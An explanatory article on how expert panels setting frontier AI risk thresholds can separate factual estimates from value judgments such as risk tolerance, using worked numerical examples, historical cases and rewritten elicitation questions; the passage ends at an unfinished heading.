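# Separating factual from value judgments in expert panels that set AI risk thresholds

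## What an AI risk threshold is and why it mixes facts with values

An AI risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much risk of harm a company or government will accept from an AI system before it requires further safeguards. The idea comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In AI it applies mainly to frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a few decisions about them, such as whether to start a large training run or release the resulting model, can put very many people at risk. Setting a threshold requires estimating how likely the harms are, which experts can do at least in part. It also requires deciding how much risk to accept, a value judgment that expertise in virology or computer security does not settle.

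Thresholds became an international commitment in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks naming the point at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government's press release, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations have joined since. A laboratory can measure how well a model guides a novice through a procedure, but deciding whether the result is intolerable requires a value judgment. In Seoul the companies agreed to make that judgment themselves, with input from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate".

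### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) both take this definition from international standards. Some management standards define risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, including good ones. The narrower definition works better for thresholds because it counts only harm as risk, and benefits are considered later as a reason to accept more risk.

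A risk threshold is a likelihood and severity of harm above which a company or regulator will not accept a risk without further measures. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This template limits marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds to a stated baseline.

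Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company requires further safeguards or a halt. Companies use them because testing what a model can do is far easier than estimating the probability of a rare attack. But ability is only a stand-in for risk. The same model is more dangerous when there are many would-be attackers, and less dangerous where society has prepared its defences. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was. Ziosi and colleagues still found much the same two years later.

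### How a risk model connects the two

A risk model connects a capability threshold to a risk threshold. It describes the steps from an AI capability to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. In the process Koessler and colleagues set out, someone first defines the risk threshold, then builds the risk model, and then uses the model to find the capability at which risk would exceed the threshold.

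Suppose, using invented figures, that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack. One in ten acquires a suitable agent, one in twenty of those produces enough of it, and one in five of those releases it effectively. That makes 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If an attack kills 10,000 people on average, the baseline is 100 expected deaths a year. An AI model that helps only with production, and raises the success rate at that step from 5% to 10%, doubles the total, so its marginal risk is 100 expected deaths a year.

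Now let someone decide that an AI model may add 50 expected deaths a year and no more. Working backwards:

highest permitted success at production = 0.05 + 50 ÷ (10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000) = 0.075

The capability threshold is then the level of ability that brings attackers to a 7.5% success rate at the production step, and evaluators can test for it.

The figure of 50 is a tolerance, the highest level of risk that someone is willing to accept for a stated activity. Lowering it to 10 reduces the permitted success rate to 5.5%. The permitted rate also falls, to 6.25%, if the tolerance stays at 50 but the experts conclude that twenty groups a year are trying instead of ten. Both changes make the capability threshold stricter, so a reader who sees only the published threshold cannot tell whether the panel has learned something about terrorists or has become more cautious.

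Real risk models have many more branches than this, and Ziosi and colleagues describe risk modeling for frontier AI as still at an early stage. A better model would make the estimates more precise, but someone would still have to choose the 50 on other grounds.

### One biological-weapons threshold, marked up

A factual judgment is an expert's estimate of how the world is or would be, and evidence could in principle show that it is wrong. A value judgment is a choice about what matters, how much, and to whom, and evidence alone cannot settle it. In the example, the estimates of ten groups and a one-in-twenty success rate are factual judgments, however uncertain, and the limit of 50 deaths is a value judgment.

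Company thresholds rarely come apart so neatly, because they consist of words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the framework of the company that develops the Claude models, has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to create or obtain and then deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". For biological weapons, the phrases divide roughly like this:

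| Phrase | What needs evidence | What needs a choice |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" | How much more often people succeed with the model than without it | How large a gain counts as significant, and against which baseline |
| "basic technical backgrounds" | How well people with such training perform, and how many might try | Which attackers this line should guard against |
| "create/obtain and deploy" | Which steps the model makes easier | Whether help with one step is enough, or only help with the whole chain |
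| "serious potential" | The probability that the weapon works | How high a probability is serious |
| "catastrophic damages" | The likely deaths, injuries and economic losses | Which losses count, and how many make a catastrophe |

"Significantly" is the hardest word in the threshold to interpret. If a trial found that 5 of 100 novices completed a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 15 of 100 completed it with a model's help, two panel members could fully accept that result and still disagree about whether the help was significant. One might emphasize that the success rate tripled, and the other that 85 people still failed. A bigger trial would measure both rates more precisely but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

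Some of these choices can be written down, as Anthropic does elsewhere in the same policy. A footnote to its separate threshold for novel weapons explains catastrophic potential as the potential for events with consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. This is still a value judgment, but readers can see it and object to it, and experts can estimate the chance of an event that severe. The threshold for known weapons has no such comparison. The factual side is also incomplete. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

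### What an expert panel has authority over

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a company, regulator or standards body asks for a judgment. A panel on biological weapons might include virologists, investigators of past attacks and engineers who test AI models. Panel members may talk until they agree on a text, or they may take part in an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' estimates, usually as probabilities with ranges.

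Organisations turn to expert panels because they lack the usual evidence for estimating risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that past AI incidents offer little data, and that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on possible attackers and society's weak points. A panel can combine what each knows.

A virologist's estimate of how often amateurs fail to grow a pathogen deserves more weight than a layperson's, because the virologist has watched people try and others can find out if the estimate is wrong. Expertise is the right kind of authority for this question, but even here it has limits in AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have done little to establish when expert elicitation is appropriate in AI and where it fails.

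The same virologist's training can't settle whether 50 expected deaths a year is acceptable for a model that also speeds up drug research. The answer depends on how to weigh some people's deaths against cures for others, and the people who would bear the risk have at least as good a claim to decide that as the virologist does. Koessler and colleagues list several such choices involved in setting any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards may excuse a higher risk, and whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and by how much. Experts can inform all of these choices, since they know how much research a stricter limit would prevent and what an epidemic does to a hospital. That is a good reason to hear from them first, but it gives them no special right to choose.

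Such choices leave regulators room to set very different thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Some of that 100,000-fold spread surely reflects real differences in the value of the activities and the cost of safety, but someone had to decide how much those differences should count.

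### Two worries about dividing the work

Critics worry that technical panels settle public questions in the name of science, which can happen without bad faith. Suppose a company asks its panel at what level of ability a model becomes too dangerous to release. The answer depends on how much risk is acceptable. If nobody has specified that, the members use their own judgment, perhaps without noticing, and the result looks like a finding. In the invented example, 7.5% and 5.5% would look equally scientific in a report. Koessler and colleagues observe that the ethical viewpoint behind a criterion for acceptable risk is rarely explicit, and that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they develop or deploy a model. Numbers can make the problem worse, because a precise-looking figure is harder for an outsider to challenge than an open statement of preference. Ziosi and colleagues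 warn that risk scores, used badly, hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

The opposite worry is that too strict a separation leaves experts answering useless questions. Before anyone can estimate a risk, someone has to decide which harms count, over what period and to whom, and those are partly value judgments. Suppose an official who knows nothing about biology makes these decisions alone and gives the panel a finished questionnaire. The official might well ask about harm within twelve months, which Koessler and colleagues note fits the yearly business cycle. But they also note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. The panel would then correctly report a low risk, and the report would miss most of what the official was afraid of. An expert who was allowed to ask what the estimate was for would have quickly caught the mistake. A deeper version of the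 objection, which needs a separate answer, is that no estimate is ever wholly free of values.

Both worries are sound, but too much separation is the less pressing one because AI risk thresholds are currently far from it. Thresholds like Anthropic's combine facts and value choices in a single adverb.

### Who sets the thresholds in December 2026

AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and has issued five versions of it in 2026 alone. The May version revised the threshold for novel weapons, and the July version is still in force, according to the page that Anthropic updated on 2 December. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to do so. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting that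 framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The same company therefore set the threshold, judged that a model had met it, and was already working on a new one. This may all have been reasonable, but outsiders had no formal part in choosing where the threshold should be.

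New laws have begun to make the process more transparent. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. This approach largely lets developers decide how much risk is tolerable. In US aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and manufacturers have to meet it, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

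## How to split a threshold into questions of fact and questions of value

A dispute over police bullets led to one of the best-known attempts to separate facts from values in a public decision. In 1974 the Denver police department decided to change its handgun ammunition because, it said, round-nosed bullets too often failed to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that hollow-points were outlawed dum-dum bullets and caused worse injuries. Public hearings followed, and both sides appealed to ballistics experts. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how people argued for or against particular bullets without making clear the basis for their preferences. A listener couldn't tell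 whether a supporter of the hollow-point believed that it ricocheted less or cared more about officers' safety than about suspects' injuries.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published their study of the dispute in 1976, thought that the two groups had ended up in each other's jobs. Policy makers were judging ballistics without any training in it, and ballistics experts were making policy, poorly. Hammond and Adelman therefore gave each group its own question. They first found out from policy makers what mattered in a police bullet, and arrived at three things: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of the three. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings using weights, which amounts to this formula:

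score = w₁ × stopping effectiveness + w₂ × low risk of serious injury + w₃ × low risk to bystanders

The ratings are factual judgments and the weights are value judgments. Hammond and Adelman set the three weights equal. Changing the weights can change the choice, as an example with invented ratings out of 100 shows. Bullet X scores 80 for stopping effectiveness, 40 for low risk of injury and 45 for low risk to bystanders. Bullet Y scores 60, 65 and 70. With equal weights, Y has the higher overall score, 65 to 55. Someone who accepts all these ratings but gives stopping effectiveness a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each would choose X, by 72.5 to 61.5.

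The bullet selected in Denver had greater stopping effectiveness than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and it went into use.

The method succeeded in Denver, but the case was unusually easy. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three counts, so any set of positive weights would have favoured the change, and the weights mattered only for choosing among the new bullets. The decisive discovery was factual. A bullet's stopping effectiveness depends mainly on the width of the entry wound, and its danger to bystanders depends mainly on how far it penetrates, so a bullet could do well on both. People who argued about whole bullets had missed this. With AI thresholds, one option is seldom better on every count, because a stricter threshold nearly always means giving up something that somebody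 values, so the choice depends on the weights.

Equal weights were not neutral either. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so whatever property of the bullets lay behind both ratings received two thirds of the total weight. An AI panel that scored deaths, hospital admissions and strain on the health service separately would similarly give extra weight to whatever lay behind those scores, perhaps without meaning to.

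### A rule for capability thresholds

Adelman later distinguished a third kind of judgment in cases like Denver, the evaluative judgment, which combines factual and value judgments into a decision. Policy makers should supply the values, technical experts should supply the facts, and an explicit method should combine them. For an AI capability threshold, that method can be very simple.

Suppose a company sorts its models into levels of ability, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and defines each level so that evaluators can test for it. Choose one harm, such as a biological attack that kills 100,000 people. Let r(k) be the marginal risk of that harm, as a yearly probability, from a model at level k with no further safeguards. Let t be the tolerance, expressed in the same way. Then:

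capability threshold = the lowest level k at which r(k) > t

Because the severity of the harm is fixed, the risk is a probability and can be compared with the threshold. A company that also worries about smaller attacks needs a separate r and t for each size. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries usually do this for different numbers of deaths.

To apply the rule, experts have to estimate:

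- how many people would attempt such an attack, and with what skills
- how often they would succeed at each step, with and without the model
- what a successful attack would do to people and to the economy
- what the safeguards would cost, how well they would work, and which useful work they would block

Whoever is responsible for the values has to choose:

- which harms count, over what period and in which places
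- the baseline against which to measure added risk
- how much benefit justifies how much harm
- how much to spend on reducing a risk
- how to weigh a missed danger against a false alarm

The experts' last item is not used to calculate r(k), but it belongs with the facts because nobody can choose a sensible tolerance without it. The first two value choices have to come before any estimate because they define the event whose probability is r(k).

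### Fixing the question first

If nobody defines the question, experts can disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *What to Do When the Experts Disagree* (Stoto, 1982) examines a company's plan for a liquefied natural gas terminal at Point Conception, California. Gas leaking from a ship or tank could form a flammable cloud, drift over an inhabited area and ignite. A consultancy working for the company, another working for the state's utility regulator, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission assessed the danger. The regulator's consultancy put the chance of an accident with ten or more deaths at about one in 100 million per year. The company's consultancy gave an estimate more than 400 times lower.

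The three assessors disagreed partly because no good data existed on how likely each person caught in the cloud was to ignite it. The company's consultancy guessed 10% and the federal commission 0.25%. But the assessors had also answered different questions. The commission considered only accidents to ships. The company's consultancy assumed larger ships and more storage tanks than the other two did, and counted 90 people at risk, while the commission counted 15. They also reported their results in different units. Stoto calls such disagreements spurious and warns that they are hard to remove afterwards because someone would have to redo the calculations almost from scratch.

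An AI panel can avoid most of this by settling a few points in advance, including how many routes to harm a single tolerance covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US space industry once limited the risk from each of three launch hazards to 30 in a million, and later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which barely changed the total. If a panel did the reverse, and applied a tolerance of 0.05% separately to each of five kinds of biological attack, it would accept a total of 0.25% without saying so.

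The panel also needs to know what geographical area a threshold covers. US nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant when they limit the risk to individuals, and within 50 miles when they limit the risk to society. AI companies sell their services worldwide, so a geographical limit may make little sense for them. The panel also needs to know whether to count only harm that comes directly from an AI system or its wider effects too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could include attacks by malicious users but exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces.

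The baseline is the most contentious of these points. Added risk should be an absolute amount, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it is unclear whether the baseline should be a world without AI or a world that already contains competitors' models. A company that uses the second baseline will find that its own model adds little risk if many capable models already exist. Koessler and colleagues point out that if every company also allowed for the models it expected from its rivals, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Experts can calculate r(k) against either baseline, but choosing between them requires a value judgment about what a company is responsible for.

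### The case for estimating likelihoods separately

With the question fixed, Stoto recommends explicitly estimating the probabilities of one, ten or a hundred deaths, and only then deciding whether the terminal's economic benefits outweigh that risk to life. The reasons are mostly practical. The science may be too complicated for any one person to master, so separate estimates let specialists contribute the parts they know. Reviewers can check an explicit probability more easily than a verdict that a terminal is safe. Explicit estimates also show where experts' knowledge is weak, which helps direct later research. Other policy makers can also use the same estimates for other decisions. This could matter a great deal for AI, because the same model is sold in countries whose governments may tolerate very different risks. Each government could apply its own t to the same estimates. If a new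 vaccine then made an attack less deadly, experts would revise r(k), and no government would have to reopen its debate about t.

Stoto concedes that the separation may seem difficult and unnatural, and that experts may not manage to keep their policy views out of their estimates. This limitation is serious, but it is mainly a reason for panels to be careful in how they ask for estimates, because an expert who skews a probability can do at least as much damage when that probability is only implicit in a recommendation.

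### Three trade-offs inside the tolerance

Choosing a single number for the tolerance t means settling all three normative trade-offs that Koessler and colleagues identify, which concern benefits, the cost of safeguards and the two kinds of error.

People may reasonably accept more risk from an activity that does more good. Shipping regulators have tried to quantify this. They took aviation as their model of an acceptably safe industry, calculated its benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which works tolerably well for freight but would work badly for AI, because a fundamental scientific advance may earn its developer very little.

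A regulator can account for mitigation costs by tolerating more risk where safeguards are expensive, or by setting two limits, as the British nuclear industry and many others do. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. Engineers can supply the costs and the size of the risk reduction, but they have no special knowledge of when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and critics have complained that the standard is vague.

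Since every estimate of harm, benefit and cost may be wrong, someone also has to decide which errors would be worse. A lower tolerance for risk leads to fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, in which a company pays for safeguards it didn't need. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a larger margin of safety where the harm is more consequential and harder to reverse. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would justify. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the permitted yearly probability is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and one in 10 million for one that kills 100. The larger accident kills ten times as many people but has to be a hundred times rarer, so each death in it counts ten times as heavily.

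Caution of this kind should enter the calculation only once, through t. In the Point Conception case, the regulator's consultancy assumed that everyone inside a burning gas cloud would be a casualty, because it was hard to model how much buildings would protect people. If experts make a cautious assumption like this at each of four steps, and each one doubles the probability, the final estimate is sixteen times too high. A policy maker who then adds a margin of safety doesn't know how much caution the estimate already includes.

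### Two experts who agree on level 3

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a panel doesn't separate questions of fact from questions of value. A company asks two experts at which of four capability levels it should require further safeguards against an attack that kills 100,000 people. Expert A believes that a level 1 model would add 0.001% to the yearly chance of such an attack, and that each further level would multiply the added risk by ten. Expert B's estimates are a tenth of A's at every level. Nobody has told them how much risk is acceptable, so each applies a personal limit, which is 0.05% a year for A and 0.005% for B.

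| Capability level | Expert A's estimate | Expert B's estimate | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.000316% | 0.00055% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00316% | 0.0055% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0316% | 0.055% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.316% | 0.55% |

A's estimates first exceed 0.05% at level 3, the same level at which B's estimates first exceed 0.005%. The experts report that they agree, and the company publishes level 3 as the unanimous view of its panel.

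The two experts disagree tenfold about how dangerous the models are and tenfold about how much danger to accept, but these differences happen to cancel out, so both recommend level 3. Suppose a large laboratory trial convinces them both that A's estimates were right. A still wants level 3, but B, with a tolerance of 0.005%, now wants level 2. If the trial instead convinces them that B's estimates were right, B stays at level 3 and A moves to level 4. Either way, resolving their disagreement about the facts ends their agreement on the threshold. The company sees only their recommendations, so it might well conclude that the trial's results were confusing.

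### Pooling the estimates

If the company had asked for the estimates alone, it could have combined them. One common method is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. At level 3 this gives √(0.1% × 0.01%) = 0.0316%. Stoto supports the geometric mean for small risks because their order of magnitude matters most. When two estimates are 10,000 times apart, the lower one hardly affects the ordinary average, which is about half the higher one. The geometric mean lies midway between them in orders of magnitude.

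In the pooled estimates, the added risk at level 3 is 0.0316%. The threshold is therefore level 4 under A's tolerance of 0.05%, but level 3 under B's tolerance of 0.005%. The company can now put the choice between the two tolerances to whoever has the authority to make it, along with the risk each option would carry.

The pooling method also affects the threshold. Someone who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right should estimate the risk at level 3 as the ordinary average, 0.055%, which is just above A's tolerance. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean lowers the threshold from level 4 to level 3 at A's tolerance, and from level 3 to level 2 at B's. There is a good argument for the ordinary average whenever the tolerance comes from comparing costs with expected losses, because the geometric mean understates the expected loss if the higher estimate has a real chance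 of being correct. A panel should choose its method before it sees the estimates, and report both results where they lead to different levels.

A pooled figure also hides how uncertain an estimate from only two experts is. Stoto suggests treating independent estimates as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and estimating the standard deviation as 0.886 times the distance between two of them. A and B are one power of ten apart, so the standard deviation is 0.886 powers of ten. On these assumptions, the middle 80% of the distribution for level 3 runs from about 0.0023% to 0.43%. That range is much wider than the gap between A and B, and it includes both experts' tolerances.

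Sometimes a panel shouldn't pool its experts' estimates. If the experts fall into two schools, for example because they believe in different models of how a disease spreads, neither school will think a figure in the middle is correct. That figure will also depend on how many members of each school the company happened to invite. Stoto suggests reporting a separate average for each school. No formula can correct for a danger that every expert left out. Two of Stoto's colleagues who had studied the Point Conception reports closely gave substantially higher estimates than the formulas produced, partly because they allowed for sabotage.

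### Working out a tolerance from costs

A and B simply stated their tolerances. Regulators have several ways to arrive at one, and a break-even calculation shows most clearly how the value judgments enter. Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million a year and fully prevent the added risk. Suppose also that the government values the prevention of one death at $10 million, so that an attack killing 100,000 people represents a loss of $1 trillion. The safeguards are worth buying when the expected loss they prevent exceeds their cost:

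r(k) × $1 trillion > $200 million

The tolerance is the value of r(k) at which the two sides are equal:

t = $200 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year

On the pooled estimates, level 2 adds 0.00316% and level 3 adds 0.0316%, so the threshold is level 3. If someone else weighs the deaths ten times as heavily, at $100 million each, the loss becomes $10 trillion, the tolerance falls to 0.002%, and the threshold moves to level 2, even though no expert has revised an estimate. A tenfold weight is not outlandish, since Dutch nuclear regulators apply the same factor when they compare an accident that kills 100 people with one that kills ten. Both results hold whether the panel pools by geometric mean or by ordinary average.

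The threshold for each combination of tolerance and estimates is as follows:

| Tolerance | With A's estimates | With the geometric mean | With B's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| 0.02% | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 0.005% | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| 0.002% | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

A panel can also use a table like this to judge whether further research is worthwhile. Stoto observes that experts can stop their research if every estimate within the range of uncertainty leads to the same decision. Here, A's estimates lead to a threshold one level stricter than B's at each of the four tolerances, so finding out who is right would be useful whichever tolerance the government chose.

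The break-even calculation depends on several assumptions, including how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only half of the added risk, they would be worth buying only above 0.04%, and on the geometric mean the threshold would rise to level 4. Weaker safeguards lead to a laxer threshold because the calculation determines only whether the safeguards are worth their price, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At level 4, half-effective safeguards would leave an added risk of about 0.16% a year. A company in that position needs a second limit, above which it will not release the model at all.

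The $200 million may also be too low. If the safeguards blocked medical research worth another $300 million a year, their true cost would be $500 million and the tolerance would be 0.05%, the same as A's. The figure alone doesn't show whether A reached it by valuing research highly or by caring less about deaths than the government does.

Another assumption is that everybody's losses count, whoever pays for the safeguards. Suppose a company considers only its own losses and would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion in damages. Its break-even tolerance is $200 million ÷ $10 billion, or 2% a year, a hundred times the government's. The company could accept every factual judgment the panel had made and still conclude that, by either expert's estimates, no model at any of the four levels requires safeguards.

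Finally, the calculation gives a small chance of an enormous loss the same weight as a certain loss of the same average size. It also assumes that the safeguards cost the same at every level and protect against nothing else. Someone who thinks a catastrophe deserves more weight than its average cost can give it more, as in the tenfold example. If the safeguards also stopped other crimes, that benefit would reduce their net cost and lower the tolerance.

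### When to override the rule

Koessler and colleagues do not think a company should follow such a rule mechanically. They think estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that a risk threshold should inform, but not determine, the choice of a capability threshold. In their example, a company's risk estimates suggest that one of its capability thresholds is too lax, but the company might keep that threshold because the capability has substantial benefits or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates.

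Both reasons may be sound, but one is a question of value and the other a question of fact. If the benefits justify more risk, then t was too low, and whoever chose it should raise it openly and apply the new figure to other risks with similar benefits. If the estimates are unreliable, the problem is in r(k), and the experts should be able to say which step they doubt and what evidence would settle it. An unreliable estimate may be too low as easily as too high, so distrust can also be a reason for a stricter threshold. If the rule gives level 3 and the company chooses level 4, it must either accept the added risk implied by the pooled estimates, at least 0.0316% a year, or explain why the true figure is lower.

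## How to ask experts for the factual part alone

The rule for capability thresholds needs r(k), the risk that a model at each level would add. For very rare attacks, nobody has enough records to calculate it. Experts can estimate it, but their estimates are not always worth collecting. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), the engineer Granger Morgan discussed when to collect them. Morgan thinks that elicitation is not a cheap or easy alternative to research, and that an organisation should start from the best research it can get and elicit judgments only if it will still know too little when it has to decide. Morgan also separates topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does.

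By this standard, a panel on biological weapons shouldn't estimate how often novices fail to grow human cells if there is time to test a hundred of them. It might reasonably ask intelligence analysts to estimate how many groups will attempt an attack in the next two years, since they know something about this and no experiment can measure it. The same analysts would probably have very little evidence for an estimate about 2050, but someone reading both estimates in a table couldn't tell that the second was less reliable.

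AI panels rely on elicitation partly because tests measure an AI system's abilities rather than its risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. They warn that relying too heavily on experts to fill this gap moves the uncertainty into subjective judgment without reducing it. They also found that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from, so a panel still needs to see test results and records of past incidents.

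### The procedure in order

The organisers first fix the harm, the period, the place and the baseline in one sentence that every expert receives. It might describe a deliberate release of a biological agent in 2028, anywhere in the world, that kills at least 100,000 people within a year, compared with a world in which no model above level 1 is available. Several of these choices are value judgments, so the experts take them as given. They should still read a draft of the sentence, because they will notice if it describes an event that nobody could later confirm or rule out.

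*Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that experts assessing two flame retardants thought misunderstood questions might have affected the results. They had different ideas of what counted as a policy action. Some gave an ethical argument for restricting the chemicals before there was enough proof of harm, which is a good argument but not an estimate of toxicity. The experts also wanted an "I don't know" option, which they considered very different from "very low confidence". An AI panel's questionnaire should include one so that people who know only about viruses don't have to guess about terrorism.

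Next, the organisers define each capability level by test results that an outsider could check. If level 3 means "expert-level help with virology", each expert will imagine a different model, and their estimates will differ for that reason alone. A better definition of level 3 is that, in an eight-week trial, 25% of novices with the model complete three named laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of novices with only the internet. The organisers should also specify who can use the model and whether its safeguards work, since a model is less useful to an attacker if it refuses dangerous requests.

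The experts then break the path to harm into steps, and each question asked is only about attackers who succeeded at the step before. Take ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Suppose 40% of attackers get into a company's network and a quarter of those lock the files, so 10% of all attackers succeed. An expert asked only "How often do attackers manage to lock the files?" may well answer 10%. If the organisers multiply that by 40%, they get 4%, which is too low because the 10% already accounts for the difficulty of getting in.

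It also helps to ask experts about things they could have seen, as *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends. For example, a laboratory supervisor who has watched students fail can say how many of 100 would finish a task, so that is a better question than asking for a "risk multiplier", which the supervisor has never observed.

Splitting an estimate into more steps does not always improve it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that may depend on each other, and that most current models assume they don't. Participants in their workshop doubted that fine detail was worthwhile with such sparse data. They also worried that risk models cover only some routes to harm and so give a lower bound on the total. A panel can partly correct for this by asking last for the probability of the same harm by any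 route not already covered.

For every step and level, the experts give numbers with ranges. Morgan considers words alone inadequate for expressing uncertainty. One expert's "unlikely" may mean 20% and another's 1%, and that difference would move the threshold by a level or more in the earlier two-expert example.

Experts should also write down their reasons. The rest of the panel can then check a reason such as "amateurs usually contaminate the culture". If an expert writes "I doubled it to be on the safe side", the facilitator can see that the estimate includes a value judgment and ask for the figure before the doubling.

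The organisers should withhold any proposed threshold or tolerance until the experts have given their estimates. An expert who knows that the tolerance is 0.05% also knows that an estimate of 0.06% will lead to further safeguards and that 0.04% will not. Even an honest expert may drift towards a number they have already seen. Seeing an existing estimate can have the same effect, and researchers who built a set of cyber risk models worried that reviewers who saw a finished baseline would stay too close to it. Companies publish their capability thresholds, and most experts will have read them, so the organisers can't keep everything secret. They can at least ask about several levels on either side of the published one and keep the tolerance to themselves.

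### Three questions to rewrite

"Is this uplift significant?" is a natural question for a company to ask, since its own policy may well contain the word. (Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's chances that comes from using a model.) Jackson and colleagues make a similar complaint about "meaningful uplift", which picks out the right danger but gives nobody a quantity to enforce. "Significant" has a further problem. To a statistician it means that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference, so in a large enough trial a trivial improvement is significant. A better version is:

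> Of 100 people with a biology degree and no laboratory experience, how many would complete these three tasks in eight weeks (a) with the internet alone, and (b) with the internet and this model?

After the rewriting, experts no longer have to judge how large a gain matters, or guess who is getting the help and what to compare it with. Whoever sets the tolerance receives two numbers and can decide how much the difference between them matters.

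"Is this model dangerous?" leaves even more to the expert, who has to choose a harm, imagine a user, compare the model with something, perhaps set its benefits against its risks, and then decide how much risk deserves the word. Two experts could say yes for entirely different reasons. The panel could ask instead:

> What is the probability that a deliberate release of a biological agent in 2028 kills at least 100,000 people within a year, anywhere in the world, (a) if no model above level 1 is available, and (b) if a level 3 model is also available to the public without further safeguards?

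This removes the cut-off between dangerous and safe, and any private weighing of benefits. Subtracting (a) from (b) gives r(3) if the two imagined worlds are otherwise the same.

The most tempting of the three is "At what level should safeguards apply?", because it seems to save everyone a calculation. It is also the question that produced the false agreement between experts A and B. No single factual question can replace it, so the panel needs a set:

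> For each level from 1 to 4, what is the probability of the attack described above (a) without further safeguards, and (b) with the proposed safeguards? What would those safeguards cost each year, and which legitimate research would they block?

The factual question leaves out the word "should", so it doesn't ask experts to apply their own tolerance for risk. Some experts will feel, with some justification, that they have a recommendation to make and that nobody has asked for it. The organisers can invite recommendations once the estimates are final, and publish them separately as opinions.

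### How IDEA and SHELF run

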